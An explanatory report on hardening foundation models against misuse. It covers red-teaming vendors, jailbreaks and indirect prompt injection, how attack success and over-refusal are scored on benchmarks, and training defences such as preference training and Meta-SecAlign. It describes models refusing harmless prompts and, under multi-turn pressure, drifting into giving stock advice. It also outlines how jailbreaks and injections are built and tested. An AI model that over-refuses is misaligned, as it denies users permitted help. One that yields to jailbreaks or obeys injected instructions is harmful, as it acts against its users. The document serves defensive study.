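# Hardening foundation models against misuse: what the services cover and how their results are judged

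## What model hardening is and what a provider delivers

Model hardening means finding out how people can misuse an AI model and then changing the model, or the system around it, to make that misuse harder. The laboratories that build the largest models do a lot of this work themselves and buy parts of it from outside companies. Businesses that put someone else's model into their own products also buy it.

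Foundation models are general-purpose models that other people adapt to a wide range of tasks, so one model may underlie a chatbot, a coding assistant and an insurer's help line. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2021) introduced the name to mark such models as central yet incomplete. It warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. This is the main commercial reason for hardening, because if the laboratory fixes a weakness in the original model, its customers do not each have to find it.

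### Why a helpful model keeps harmful abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through it for weeks or months, and the model picks up broad knowledge. In post-training, which comes next and takes less computing power, they adjust how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

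Rewarding a model for helpful answers does not remove what it learned in pre-training. A model that can write working software can also write malware, because both take the same skill. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and a list like that is as useful to an intruder as to the people who patch the software. Their harder example is a user who asks about the main weaknesses of national plans against biological threats, since a health official and a terrorist could ask that question in exactly the same words.

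So developers train the model to refuse. Refusal is a learned behaviour on top of the knowledge, as shown by users who still get harmful answers out of models that normally decline to give them. If a cleverly built request gets the model to explain dangerous chemistry, that chemistry was already in the model.

Developers can also target the ability itself, either by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by "unlearning", which is further training that aims to suppress a particular ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, while unlearning has been hard to do robustly and can damage neighbouring abilities that people want. Developers therefore release models with abilities they would rather keep from some users.

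### What counts as hardening

Providers tend to use the term "model hardening" loosely. Alice's *AI Security Reference*, a product guide from a company that sells to AI laboratories, lists it as a service alongside red teaming, safety benchmarking and compliance alignment, without defining it. It makes sense to separate hardening from red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its weaknesses. Hardening requires someone to change something. If a laboratory pays for two hundred working attacks and does not act on the report, its model remains as easy to misuse as before.

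Alignment is the wider project of getting AI systems to use their abilities as people intend. It shares techniques with hardening, since both rely on further training, but hardening assumes a user who wants to cause harm and will keep trying. A model that behaves well for every ordinary user can still comply with that person's harmful requests. Hardening also doesn't address alignment faults such as flattery, which a model can have even if it resists attackers.

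Ordinary computer security protects servers, accounts and the files that hold the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its output). A person who tricks a model into giving harmful help usually just types into the normal text box from a normal account, so strong passwords don't prevent it. Security and misuse do overlap, though. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), sorts the damage it looks for into security (stolen data or credentials, but also some attacks on the model itself) and safety (illegal content, for example). The team also imitates harmless users who cause a failure by accident, so a red-team exercise also finds faults that don't involve an attacker.

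### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user. The model has to refuse a user who attempts a jailbreak, but when it meets an injection it has to ignore the hidden instructions and keep serving the user. Buyers should check what a provider means by "prompt injection", because Alice, for one, also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, where the malicious input comes from the user.

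Testers usually express the result as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which the attack works. The two shares can differ widely. For example, testers might make ten attempts at each of a hundred harmful requests. If thirty of the thousand attempts succeed, spread over twenty-five requests, the rate is 3% by attempts and 25% by requests.

How much a test result shows also depends on whether the attacks were static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) notes that simple one-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail against current models, but that attackers who use the model's refusals to revise their attempts remain a credible threat. A low success rate on a static set may therefore mean only that the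 developer has already trained the model against those attacks or similar ones.

Finally, developers can layer safeguards. They can curate the training data, train the model to refuse, put a guardrail (a separate filter or classifier) on inputs and another on outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Combining these is called defence in depth, which Bengio and colleagues define as layers of *independent* safeguards. Independence is the difficult part. If the trick that fools the model also fools the output filter, the filter adds cost but little protection.

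### The stages of an engagement

Providers describe the work under different names and few sell all of it, but a full engagement runs through roughly the same stages.

Hardening starts with a policy and a threat model. The client has to say what the model must not do, and the two sides have to agree whom they are defending against, since a bored teenager with a free account calls for different tests from someone who controls the web pages that the model reads. Alice's page for laboratories, *Foundation Models, Fortified for Endurance*, offers testing against the company's own list of harms or the client's policies. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety* lists threat modelling as a separate service, together with an analysis of the conditions in which the system is supposed to operate. The client should end up with a written standard, because without one nobody can grade an answer to the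 question about biological defence plans.

The provider then attacks the model. The business newspaper Globes, in its Hebrew report *After the Turnaround and the Name Change, the Start-up Raising $140 Million*, describes how Alice's researchers try to make a new model reveal information it should withhold, ignore its instructions or take an action nobody requested, all before launch. Software does much of the repetitive work. With a single command, Red Hat, an enterprise software company, generates sets of attack prompts across several categories of harm and runs increasingly complex jailbreak attempts against the target. The framework in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* uses one model to attack another and logs every attempt. A client can expect such a log from this stage. Trail of Bits also supplies runnable demonstrations so that the client's engineers can reproduce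 each finding.

The next step is grading, in which a human or machine judge decides which responses were really harmful. Because judges make mistakes, the Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 study used an independent panel of several judges to keep those errors out of the headline numbers. Trail of Bits rates each finding for severity and difficulty and describes how someone would exploit it. The two ratings need to stay separate because a single score wouldn't show whether the client has a severe failure that takes an expert a month to trigger or a moderate one that anybody can trigger in a minute. After grading, the client has a ranked list of findings.

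Testing becomes hardening only at the fourth stage, repair. Digital Divide Data, a data-services company, lists the usual methods: more training data, safety fine-tuning, or controls in the surrounding system. For the first two, the provider supplies examples of failures. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers need specific instances of a failure before they can train against it. The examples may suit supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns from people's ratings. For the third method, the provider supplies a filter, or labelled material from which the client can build one. Some clients get only advice, such as the remediation playbooks in HiddenLayer's *Expert Services for the World's Most Advanced AI Systems*, which are written plans that someone else has to carry out.

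After the repair, the provider tests the model again. Trail of Bits retests fixes as they arrive and leaves its test harness with the client. Replaying the old attacks shows whether the repair stopped them, but the provider needs new, adaptive attacks to find out whether slightly different ones still work. The retest should also include legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can score perfectly against attacks by refusing everything that looks suspicious, a fault known as over-refusal. Alice includes benign prompts in its evaluation sets, which makes it possible to count such refusals. The client receives a second set of scores to compare with the first. Because updates and fine-tuning change a model's behaviour, Alice also sells repeat testing after launch.

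The provider delivers a report last. Trail of Bits includes a live walkthrough and recommends changes to the client's development process to prevent the same class of fault from recurring. HiddenLayer maps the findings of its risk assessments to compliance frameworks, which helps clients that face audits.

### Who sells what

**Alice** has the widest range. The company began in 2018 as ActiveFence, tracking fraud, extremism and coordinated manipulation on large internet platforms, and changed its name in January 2026. Alice offers laboratories four things:

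- training datasets, which people write, software generates or researchers collect online
- evaluations and red teaming, by experts and by automated tools
- detection signals, meaning labelled examples of harmful and harmless content for building guardrails
- simulated browsers and business systems in which a laboratory can train and test AI agents, models that act through software tools

Carahsoft's *Alice*, a sales page for government agencies, also lists sets of indirect prompt injections written for the client's own system, and access to specialists who can create data in fields such as chemical and biological weapons safety. The company builds no general model of its own, as Globes points out, so competing laboratories can all be customers. When Alice supplies a dataset, the laboratory does the training, so Alice changes the model's weights only indirectly. It has announced material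 of this kind for NVIDIA's Nemotron models.

For companies that deploy models, Alice packages the work as WonderBuild (tests before launch), WonderFence (a live filter) and WonderCheck (later retests). The specifications list more than 120 languages for the tests and more than 20 for the filter, so a client could learn of a weakness in a language that the filter does not cover.

The company's figures are hard to interpret. When it announced a $140 million funding round in August, Alice (2026) claimed to work with eight of the ten leading AI laboratories, employ more than 150 researchers and be approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue. In January, Alice's *The "Secret Sauce" Protecting the Internet is Now Securing AI* (2026) had given the figure as seven of the ten largest foundation models. One figure counts laboratories and the other counts models, and neither announcement lists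 the ten. "Works with" is also a broad term. Google and Amazon also use Alice's technology to protect their online platforms, and the published customer list, which includes Anthropic and Deliveroo, does not show what each customer buys. The revenue figure covers the whole company. Alice says its AI business has grown by more than 500% in two years but does not give its starting size.

Press coverage adds little independent support. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* (2026) names Anthropic, Google and Nvidia as laboratories that Alice helps during training, and cites unnamed sources for a valuation of $800 million. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz: 'There are infinite ways to break an AI'*, names Anthropic, Google and Cohere and says the valuation is disputed. Large laboratories pay for the service, which is decent evidence that they find it useful, but none of these numbers measures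 whether a model became harder to misuse.

**HiddenLayer** tests clients' AI applications by attacking them, assesses clients' exposure, including risks from using other companies' models, and trains their staff. It also sells a separate platform for protection in live use. It does not list model retraining among its services. HiddenLayer advertises an 80% reduction in critical vulnerabilities across customers' models within six months but gives no method for the figure. The figure could be accurate and still mean little, because a client that repairs eight of the ten critical flaws testers found has achieved an 80% reduction even if nobody looks for new ones.

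**Trail of Bits** provides testing and advice. Its engineers examine everything from training data and hardware to deployed agents, and give the client rules and test tools that it can run itself. The company lists two public AI assessments, both from 2023, which together took six person-weeks. One covers YOLOv7, which detects objects in images, and the other covers SafeTensors, a file format for storing weights. Both are respectable security work, but neither provides evidence about jailbreaks.

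**Red Hat** tests the model and then adds guardrails around it. Its test harness builds on Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, and was still a technology preview in version 3.4 of Red Hat AI. Once the model is in live use, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails intercepts harmful outputs. Red Hat gained part of this capability by acquiring Chatterbox Labs, an outside tester. Red Hat says Chatterbox's results for Amazon's Nova models could be used directly in training.

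Toloka, a data company, makes the clearest claim to alter the model itself. According to its *AI Safety & Red Teaming*, after its red teamers find the weaknesses, its own experts apply supervised fine-tuning, debiasing and guardrail tuning, all within a few weeks. Labelbox, which sells adversarial data and tools for red teaming, promises to redo, free of charge, any data that falls short of the client's standards, but no comparable promise covers the model trained on that data.

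| Provider | Attacks the system | Changes the weights | Filters live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Indirectly: supplies data, the laboratory trains | Yes |
| HiddenLayer | Yes | No | Yes, through a separate platform |
| Trail of Bits | Yes | No | No |
| Red Hat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Toloka | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Tunes guardrails for the client |

### A model that refuses only because of its host

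The difference between changing a model and putting safeguards around it matters when a company does only one of them. Suppose a company hosts a model with no refusal training, but uses a classifier to read every request and draft answer and block the harmful ones. From the outside, the service declines to help with weapons or malware just as a carefully trained model would. Has anyone hardened the model?

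The company's filter is a form of hardening because it makes misuse harder, but it hardens the service rather than the model. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with an interface, content processing and other parts. They also separate safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones that act during use. The filter is external and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

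If a filter is a model's only protection, users need no jailbreak once someone serves the model without it. This can happen when a second host licenses the model, the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them. Trained refusals move with the weights, although anyone who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away. However, a host can improve a filter for every user at once, whereas the developer of a downloadable model cannot make anyone install a better version.

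An outside tester can't tell which layer of a hosted service produced a refusal. An attack success rate measured through the service therefore reflects the whole system, and the tester has to switch the filter off and measure again to learn about the model itself. If attacks succeed 2% of the time with the filter and 90% without it, the filter works well, and a business that will only ever offer the model through that host can reasonably plan around the 2% rate. A laboratory that intends to publish the weights has to plan around the 90% rate, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

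## Testing for harmful outputs

A test for harmful outputs needs a list of harms, prompts that might bring them out, a written policy on what counts as a violation, and a judge to apply the policy. Testers' choices about these four things can change a model's score a great deal, even when the model stays the same.

### From a list of harms to a verdict

The list of harms usually comes from either the law or a company's own rules. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark draws on US statutes and UN conventions to define three domains: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Amazon instead tests its Nova models against eight "responsible AI" categories of its own, which cover fairness and privacy as well as safety. A model that writes biased summaries of job applications would fail Amazon's fairness tests,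 but FORTRESS doesn't test for that kind of bias.

Writers then produce prompts for each category. Scale AI used experienced red teamers, who developed their prompts against a range of leading models so that the set would not target only the weaknesses of one developer's models.

The policy gets less attention than the prompts but can matter just as much. Many testers write it as instructions for the judge. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) uses *HarmBench*, a widely used test set, among others, and its judge must record a successful attack if the model helps with the request or simply "does not clearly refuse". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for another test, StrongREJECT, which require more from the judge. The judge notes whether the model refused, then separately rates how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5, choosing the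 higher mark when in doubt.

If a user asks for malware and the model replies with three paragraphs about what software is, the attack is successful under the *HarmBench* instructions because the model never refused. Under *StrongREJECT*, the reply would get low marks for specificity. A client who sees only the final percentage can't tell which scoring rule produced it. The judge is usually another language model, which adds errors of its own.

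### Plain requests, disguised requests and slow drift

The result also depends on how a request is phrased. A user may openly ask for something harmful (a plain request), or may disguise the aim or try to talk the model out of refusing (an adversarial request). *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested the same models with both kinds of request.

| Model | Failures on plain requests | Failures under jailbreaks |
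|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.33% | 9.60% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.00% | 1.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 responds almost as safely as the Claude models to plain requests, but it fails nearly one time in ten under jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on plain requests than under jailbreaks. One possible reason is that the model detects a familiar jailbreak more easily than a harmful request worded as an ordinary question. Testers need both kinds of prompt, because a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

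A model can produce harmful outputs even when no request in the conversation is objectionable. Alice (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 126 realistic conversations about finance. It used no jailbreaks or adversarial prompts, only the pressure that a client in a hurry might apply. By the seventh exchange, according to Alice, all three models were naming specific stocks, giving transaction instructions and/or dropping their disclaimers. A test such as FORTRESS, which sends one message and grades one reply, would have missed this.

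The result is plausible, but Alice's public summary lacks the detail needed to compare the models. It gives no failure rates and does not specify whether the 126 conversations were run on each model or divided among them. The "and/or" also groups a model that omitted a disclaimer with one that told a client what to sell. Alice offers the breakdown by model as a separate download.

Whether these answers are failures depends on the policy. Naming a stock is part of a licensed adviser's job, and a general chatbot that does it has not obviously harmed anyone. For a bank whose rules forbid automated advice, the same answer could be a serious breach. The bank has to supply the policy for this kind of test because the developer of a general model can't know the rules of every firm that will use it.

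### Requests that read the same from a student and an attacker

People with opposite aims can send a model the same words, as with the question about biological defence plans. If the model refuses to explain how banks detect forged identity documents, a criminology student loses an explanation that any textbook would give, but if it answers fully, a forger learns what to fix. A stricter reading of the prompt doesn't solve this dual-use problem, because the prompt contains no evidence about who is asking.

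Judges can reliably grade a model's responses to prompts whose purpose is clear. Scale AI gives the example of a historical account of a crime, which a model should provide, and a plan to repeat the crime, which it should refuse. But a test limited to such prompts leaves out ambiguous requests, which are the ones developers most need help with.

Another way is to grade the answer by how much it would help someone do harm, whoever asked. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a later benchmark from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, break harmful help into seven parts, such as how to acquire a material, how to turn it into a weapon and whom to target. Policy experts then assigned each part to one of three levels of severity:

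- generic information that still leaves most of the work to be done
- concrete help with getting past a security control or obtaining restricted materials
- information that enables immediate, severe harm, or that is itself a serious leak

Under this approach, an answer telling the student that documents have security features could score little or nothing for harm, while a working method for copying one of those features would score much higher. The student might still lose some legitimate detail, but the policy at least gives the developer a basis for deciding what the model should withhold.

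Lee and colleagues also suspected that models that refuse "how to" requests might still disclose sensitive details about military sites or infrastructure if the question sounded like one for an encyclopaedia, and they wrote 94 of their 1,235 tasks to test this. Images make it even harder to judge whether a request is safe, since a harmless sentence can become harmful beside a particular image. *VSCBench*, by Geng, Li and colleagues, contains 3,600 pairs of images and text that look or read alike but differ in whether they are safe.

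### Why a test needs harmless prompts

A test made up only of harmful requests rewards over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Training a model against such requests alone can lead it to refuse harmless ones too, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

FORTRESS has 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, 500 of them public, and pairs each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. Each adversarial prompt has its own set of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful details. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer the questions, and the majority decides. If the majority answer is yes for two questions out of five, the response scores 40. The tested model's average risk score is the average over all adversarial prompts. GPT-4o mini counts how many of the harmless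 prompts the tested model refused, which gives the over-refusal score. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score in this table, but it refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. Scale AI ranks it joint first with o3 because their margins of error overlap. Since o3 refused only about a third as many harmless prompts, most buyers would be better off with it.

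The middle of the table suggests that developers can make models much safer before they have to give up usefulness, though the extremes suggest that they do eventually face that tradeoff. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused almost the same small share of harmless prompts, yet the Claude model's risk score was well under half of Gemini's. A wish to avoid over-refusal therefore can't fully explain a risk score like Gemini's.

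The risk score combines how many answers were harmful with how harmful each one was, though it is easy to mistake for an attack success rate. The same score can therefore result from problems that need very different fixes. A score of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were harmful in every respect and the rest were clean, or that every answer contained a quarter of the harmful details.

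### FORTRESS with newer models

Scale AI's named results date from September 2025. A longer set of 46 results on the same leaderboard includes three risk scores below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the lowest being 8.24. That is a real improvement in risk, but a buyer would still need the matching over-refusal score.

*ROK-FORTRESS* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with several built for the Korean market. Lee and colleagues took 739 prompt pairs from FORTRESS and added 496 new ones. They also changed the scoring so that severe details count for more. For one response, the risk is

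$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if most judges find harmful detail $i$ in the response and 0 if they don't, and $w_i$ is a weight from 1 to 3 for its severity. A safe refusal scores zero. Suppose a prompt has two questions of weight 1 and two of weight 3, and the response contains only the two lesser details. FORTRESS would score it at 50%, while the weighted formula gives 2/8, or 25%.

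Lee and colleagues also rewrote the FORTRESS questions that penalised a response for leaving out a warning or disclaimer, so that they count only harmful content. Results depend heavily on this kind of policy choice. The missing disclaimers that Alice counted against the three models in its financial test would not count against them here. The difference between a new *ROK-FORTRESS* score and an old FORTRESS score is also not a measure of progress, because the two tests penalise different things.

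Lee and colleagues tested the same harmful aims in English and Korean and, where a prompt mentioned particular institutions or places, with both American and Korean ones. Their main finding was that the models gave less harmful help in Korean, although the researchers had expected the Korean settings to get past safeguards that developers had built with Western examples in mind. When the testers made the requests directly, without jailbreak techniques, the closed models still gave slightly less harmful help in Korean, but the open models gave more. At least some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreaks that worked less well after translation. A developer who tested only the Korean jailbreak prompts would overestimate the safety of the open models.

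### Alice's tests of Nova Premier and of image models

Commercial red teams follow much the same steps, but they publish far less. Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) is a case study of its work on Nova Premier, which Amazon released in 2025 as its most capable model. Alice's specialists wrote adversarial prompts by hand for all eight of Amazon's categories and ran them through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service. Alice calls the tests "blind", meaning that neither internal assumptions nor familiarity with the model influenced them. The team also tested other companies' models and concluded that Nova Premier was safer.

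The case study does not name those competitors. It also omits the number of prompts, the failure rates and the grading standard, so readers can't tell how large Nova Premier's lead was. It doesn't mention harmless prompts, so Nova Premier may have come out ahead by refusing more. A page with the same title, published when the company was still called ActiveFence, has no figures either.

In its technical report on Nova Premier, Amazon (2025) confirms that it hired firms including ActiveFence and Innodata, another data company, to test for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. It says that it used red teamers' feedback during development. The report does not confirm the ranking, because it compares Nova Premier with Claude and GPT models on knowledge, coding and other abilities but not on safety. It also gives no results from the red teaming.

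Berger (2025) claims in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models* that Alice cut red teaming for Amazon's Nova models from weeks to hours, and that clients can now fix weaknesses within hours or days instead of six to eight weeks. Faster testing is useful just before a launch, but a team can also finish quickly because it tested less.

Alice's ViSAFE Bench, published in November 2026, tested 14 image-generation models with 1,510 adversarial prompts and found that half of all outputs were unsafe. It also found that high refusal rates hid unsafe images.

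In a hypothetical test of two models on the same hundred adversarial prompts, the first refuses 80 and draws 20 images, while the second refuses 40 and draws 60. Each model produces 18 unsafe images, even though the first refuses twice as many prompts. Nine in ten of the images the first model draws are unsafe. It may be refusing prompts that contain obvious words and drawing whatever gets past that check. Its developer would need to look at the images to find this problem, because the refusal rate alone would not show it.

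It is unclear from the benchmark's summary whether a refusal counts as an "output". If it does, half of all the prompts led to an unsafe image; otherwise the share is lower, perhaps much lower for models that refuse a lot. Alice's 50% figure also covers only adversarial prompts, so it doesn't show what share of the pictures people ordinarily make with these models are unsafe, or which models also refuse harmless requests.

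### What a combined score conceals

Academic groups publish more of their method, and some try to cover many kinds of failure at once. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs existing benchmarks on a model and groups them into "services", one for each broad kind of fault. The original version had eight services. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (*aiXamine*, 2026) expanded it to nine services with 46 tests and used it to examine 121 models.

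Only three of the nine deal directly with harmful requests and refusals: safety alignment, jailbreak robustness and over-refusal. The others cover hallucination, code security, privacy, fairness, robustness to unfamiliar styles of writing, and "adversarial robustness". The adversarial robustness tests alter sentences with typos, swapped synonyms and similar tricks, then check whether the model still gets a language exercise right, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one. They don't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

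The platform scores each test by the share of responses that passed, then averages the test scores to get a score for each service. The published totals match a plain average of the nine service scores. Higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means that the model refused few harmless prompts.

Plain averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. In the 2025 version, a fairness test with 240 prompts counted as much towards the fairness score as one with 103,854. Some scores are also not based on pass rates. One privacy test measures the correlation between the model's judgements and people's, which can run from -1 to 1, and the platform rescales this to a range of 0 to 100. A model whose judgements were unrelated to people's would therefore score 50, which could be misread as getting half the test right.

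The larger difficulty is that very different models can end up with the same total.

| Model | Overall | Jailbreak robustness | Safety alignment | Over-refusal | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0 | 73.6 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 69.6 |
| Claude-4.5 | 80.0 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 91.1 |
| Claude-3.5 | 75.1 | 70.5 | 99.3 | 67.2 | 80.8 |

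Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 tie at 80.0 overall, although Claude-4.5 scores almost 25 points higher on jailbreak resistance. Gemma makes up the difference on other measures, including fairness and adversarial robustness. Claude-3.5 has the best safety-alignment score of any model in the study, but it refused about one harmless request in three. The overall score can also rise while an important individual score falls. GPT-5 scores nearly four points higher than GPT-4o overall, mostly because it resists jailbreaks far better, but its privacy score is almost 22 points lower.

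This comparison between Claude and Gemma is also flawed because the testers accessed proprietary models through their providers' services, with content filters left on, but ran open-weight models on their own machines. Claude's jailbreak score may therefore partly reflect a filter, whereas Gemma was tested without its developer's hosted safeguards.

Deniz and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on weighting all nine services equally. They tried six sets of weights for different users, such as a hospital that cares most about privacy and hallucination, and a firm that wants a coding assistant. Among the top 15 models, 27% of the pairwise orderings reversed from one set of weights to another, and GPT-4o moved by as much as 13 places. The broad tiers of strong and weak models stayed fairly stable. A buyer can therefore reasonably use the total score to draw up a shortlist, but not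 to choose between two models on it.

Even a single service's average score can hide large differences between categories. In the jailbreak tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points, against about 17 for safety alignment. A model with a respectable average may block one style of jailbreak almost every time but fail to block another about half the time. Deniz and colleagues publish the results by category, so a buyer who expects a particular kind of attack can look up the score for it. All the tests are in English, so a buyer who serves Korean customers would have to run separate ones.

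## Making a model resist jailbreaks

After testing, a developer knows which attacks work and can either train the model further, which changes its weights, or put filters and monitors around it. Training costs money up front but adds nothing to the price of each answer. However, it can make the model less useful, and every correction requires another training run. A filter uses computing power on every request, but the developer can replace it without changing the model.

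Refusal training and most content filters defend against users who attempt jailbreaks, while other training defends against third parties who attempt indirect prompt injections. A model that refuses every request about weapons might still forward a user's private messages because an email contained an instruction to do so. That instruction looks nothing like a weapons request, so resistance to jailbreaks is not evidence of resistance to injections.

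### Refusals, preferences and known attacks

Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect harmful requests, write or generate the reply the model should give to each, and train the model to assign that reply a high probability. The reply can be a safe partial answer instead of a flat refusal. The training set also needs full answers to harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to limit over-refusal. This method is relatively inexpensive, but the training set contains only good replies, with no examples of how a good reply differs from a slightly worse one.

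Preference training adds that comparison. Each example contains a request, a reply to encourage and a reply to discourage. A common version, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the weights to minimise

$$L = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_{\text{bad}}}{r_{\text{good}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{good}}$ is the probability the model in training gives the good reply, divided by the probability a frozen copy made before training gives it. $r_{\text{bad}}$ is the same ratio for the bad reply, and $\beta$ sets how much a change in probability counts. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.22 when $\beta$ is 1. Measuring against the frozen copy discourages the model from drifting further from it than necessary.

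In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Training therefore covers the model's own mistakes, which a fixed dataset can't do. But if the scorer rewards refusals and never penalises needless ones, the model will refuse too much. Developers usually combine these methods. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer who already uses all three can add safety examples to them with little extra work.

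In adversarial training, the red team (people or an attacking model) finds prompts that work, and the developer trains the model on each prompt paired with the answer it should have given. Then the red team tries again. Google has done this with Gemini 2.5 to defend against indirect prompt injection. It fine-tuned the model on injected instructions, attacked it adaptively, and tried the training in combination with other defences. The weakness of the method is that the model trains only on attacks that somebody has already found. It also takes a lot of skilled labour.

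### Ranking instructions and reasoning about policy

A chat model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one long text. Developers can label each part with its source and train the model on examples where the parts conflict. For example, a bank might limit its assistant to questions about accounts while a user orders it to drop the limit, or a retrieved web page might contain an order to reveal the user's balance. The training rewards the model for keeping the bank's limit and ignoring the web page's order.

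This training helps against both users and third parties, but only when instructions conflict. If a user asks for malware and the developer wrote no rule about malware, the request conflicts with no instruction, so the model's refusal has to come from something other than this training.

The ranking also may not carry over from one setting to another. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested commercial models by placing injected instructions in the output of a software tool, which those models are supposed to trust less than the user. Against GPT-5, 0.2% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with tools, and 52.6% succeeded on SEP, where the model performs an ordinary text task and the text contains an extra instruction. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 2.3% and 74.6%. These figures cover each commercial service as a whole, so they don't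 isolate the effect of any one kind of training, including Google's adversarial fine-tuning.

Developers can also train a model to work through a written policy before it answers. They give a reasoning model the policy along with harmful and borderline requests, and keep the reasoning that applies the right rule correctly. They then train the model on that reasoning without the policy in the prompt, so that it has to recall the rules. They can follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the answers against the policy.

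Developers hope that a model that reasons about the policy before answering will apply its rules to cases for which nobody wrote an example. Answers are slower and more expensive because the model has to generate the reasoning first. A user can also invent circumstances that fit one of the policy's exceptions, and a model that reasons well from false facts will still reach the wrong answer.

### Meta-SecAlign and injected instructions

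Meta-SecAlign is a complete recipe for training against indirect prompt injection, and Chen and colleagues released defended versions of two of Meta's Llama models with it. It assumes an honest user, and they put jailbreaks outside its scope. The training set takes shape as follows:

1. Take an ordinary instruction and its data, for example a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data, such as a question about the history of yoga.
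3. Have the undefended model answer the recipe request without the inserted question. This becomes the reply to encourage.
4. Have the same model answer the inserted question alone. This becomes the reply to discourage.
5. Train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

SecAlign, an earlier version of Meta-SecAlign, always inserted the extra instruction at the end. Llama 3.3 70B therefore learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, and could return an empty answer when that was the user's real request. Meta-SecAlign places nearly half of the insertions at the beginning instead.

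| Llama 3.3 70B | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| SEP attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| AlpacaFarm attack success, static attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm attack success, adaptive attack | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's perfect security score on AgentDojo is misleading, because a model that completes only 6% of its tasks gives an attacker little to hijack. The jump in completed tasks under Meta-SecAlign appeared only with this Llama model, and Chen and colleagues could not fully explain it. Results for Qwen3.6-27B are probably more typical: attack success on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and completed tasks fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

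The model also resisted injections better when it was trained on its own replies than on replies written by GPT-5. Attack success on SEP was 4.0% with its own replies and 36.2% with GPT-5's. GPT-5 is the stronger model, but its answers have a different style, and part of the training apparently taught the model to imitate that style instead of ignoring injections.

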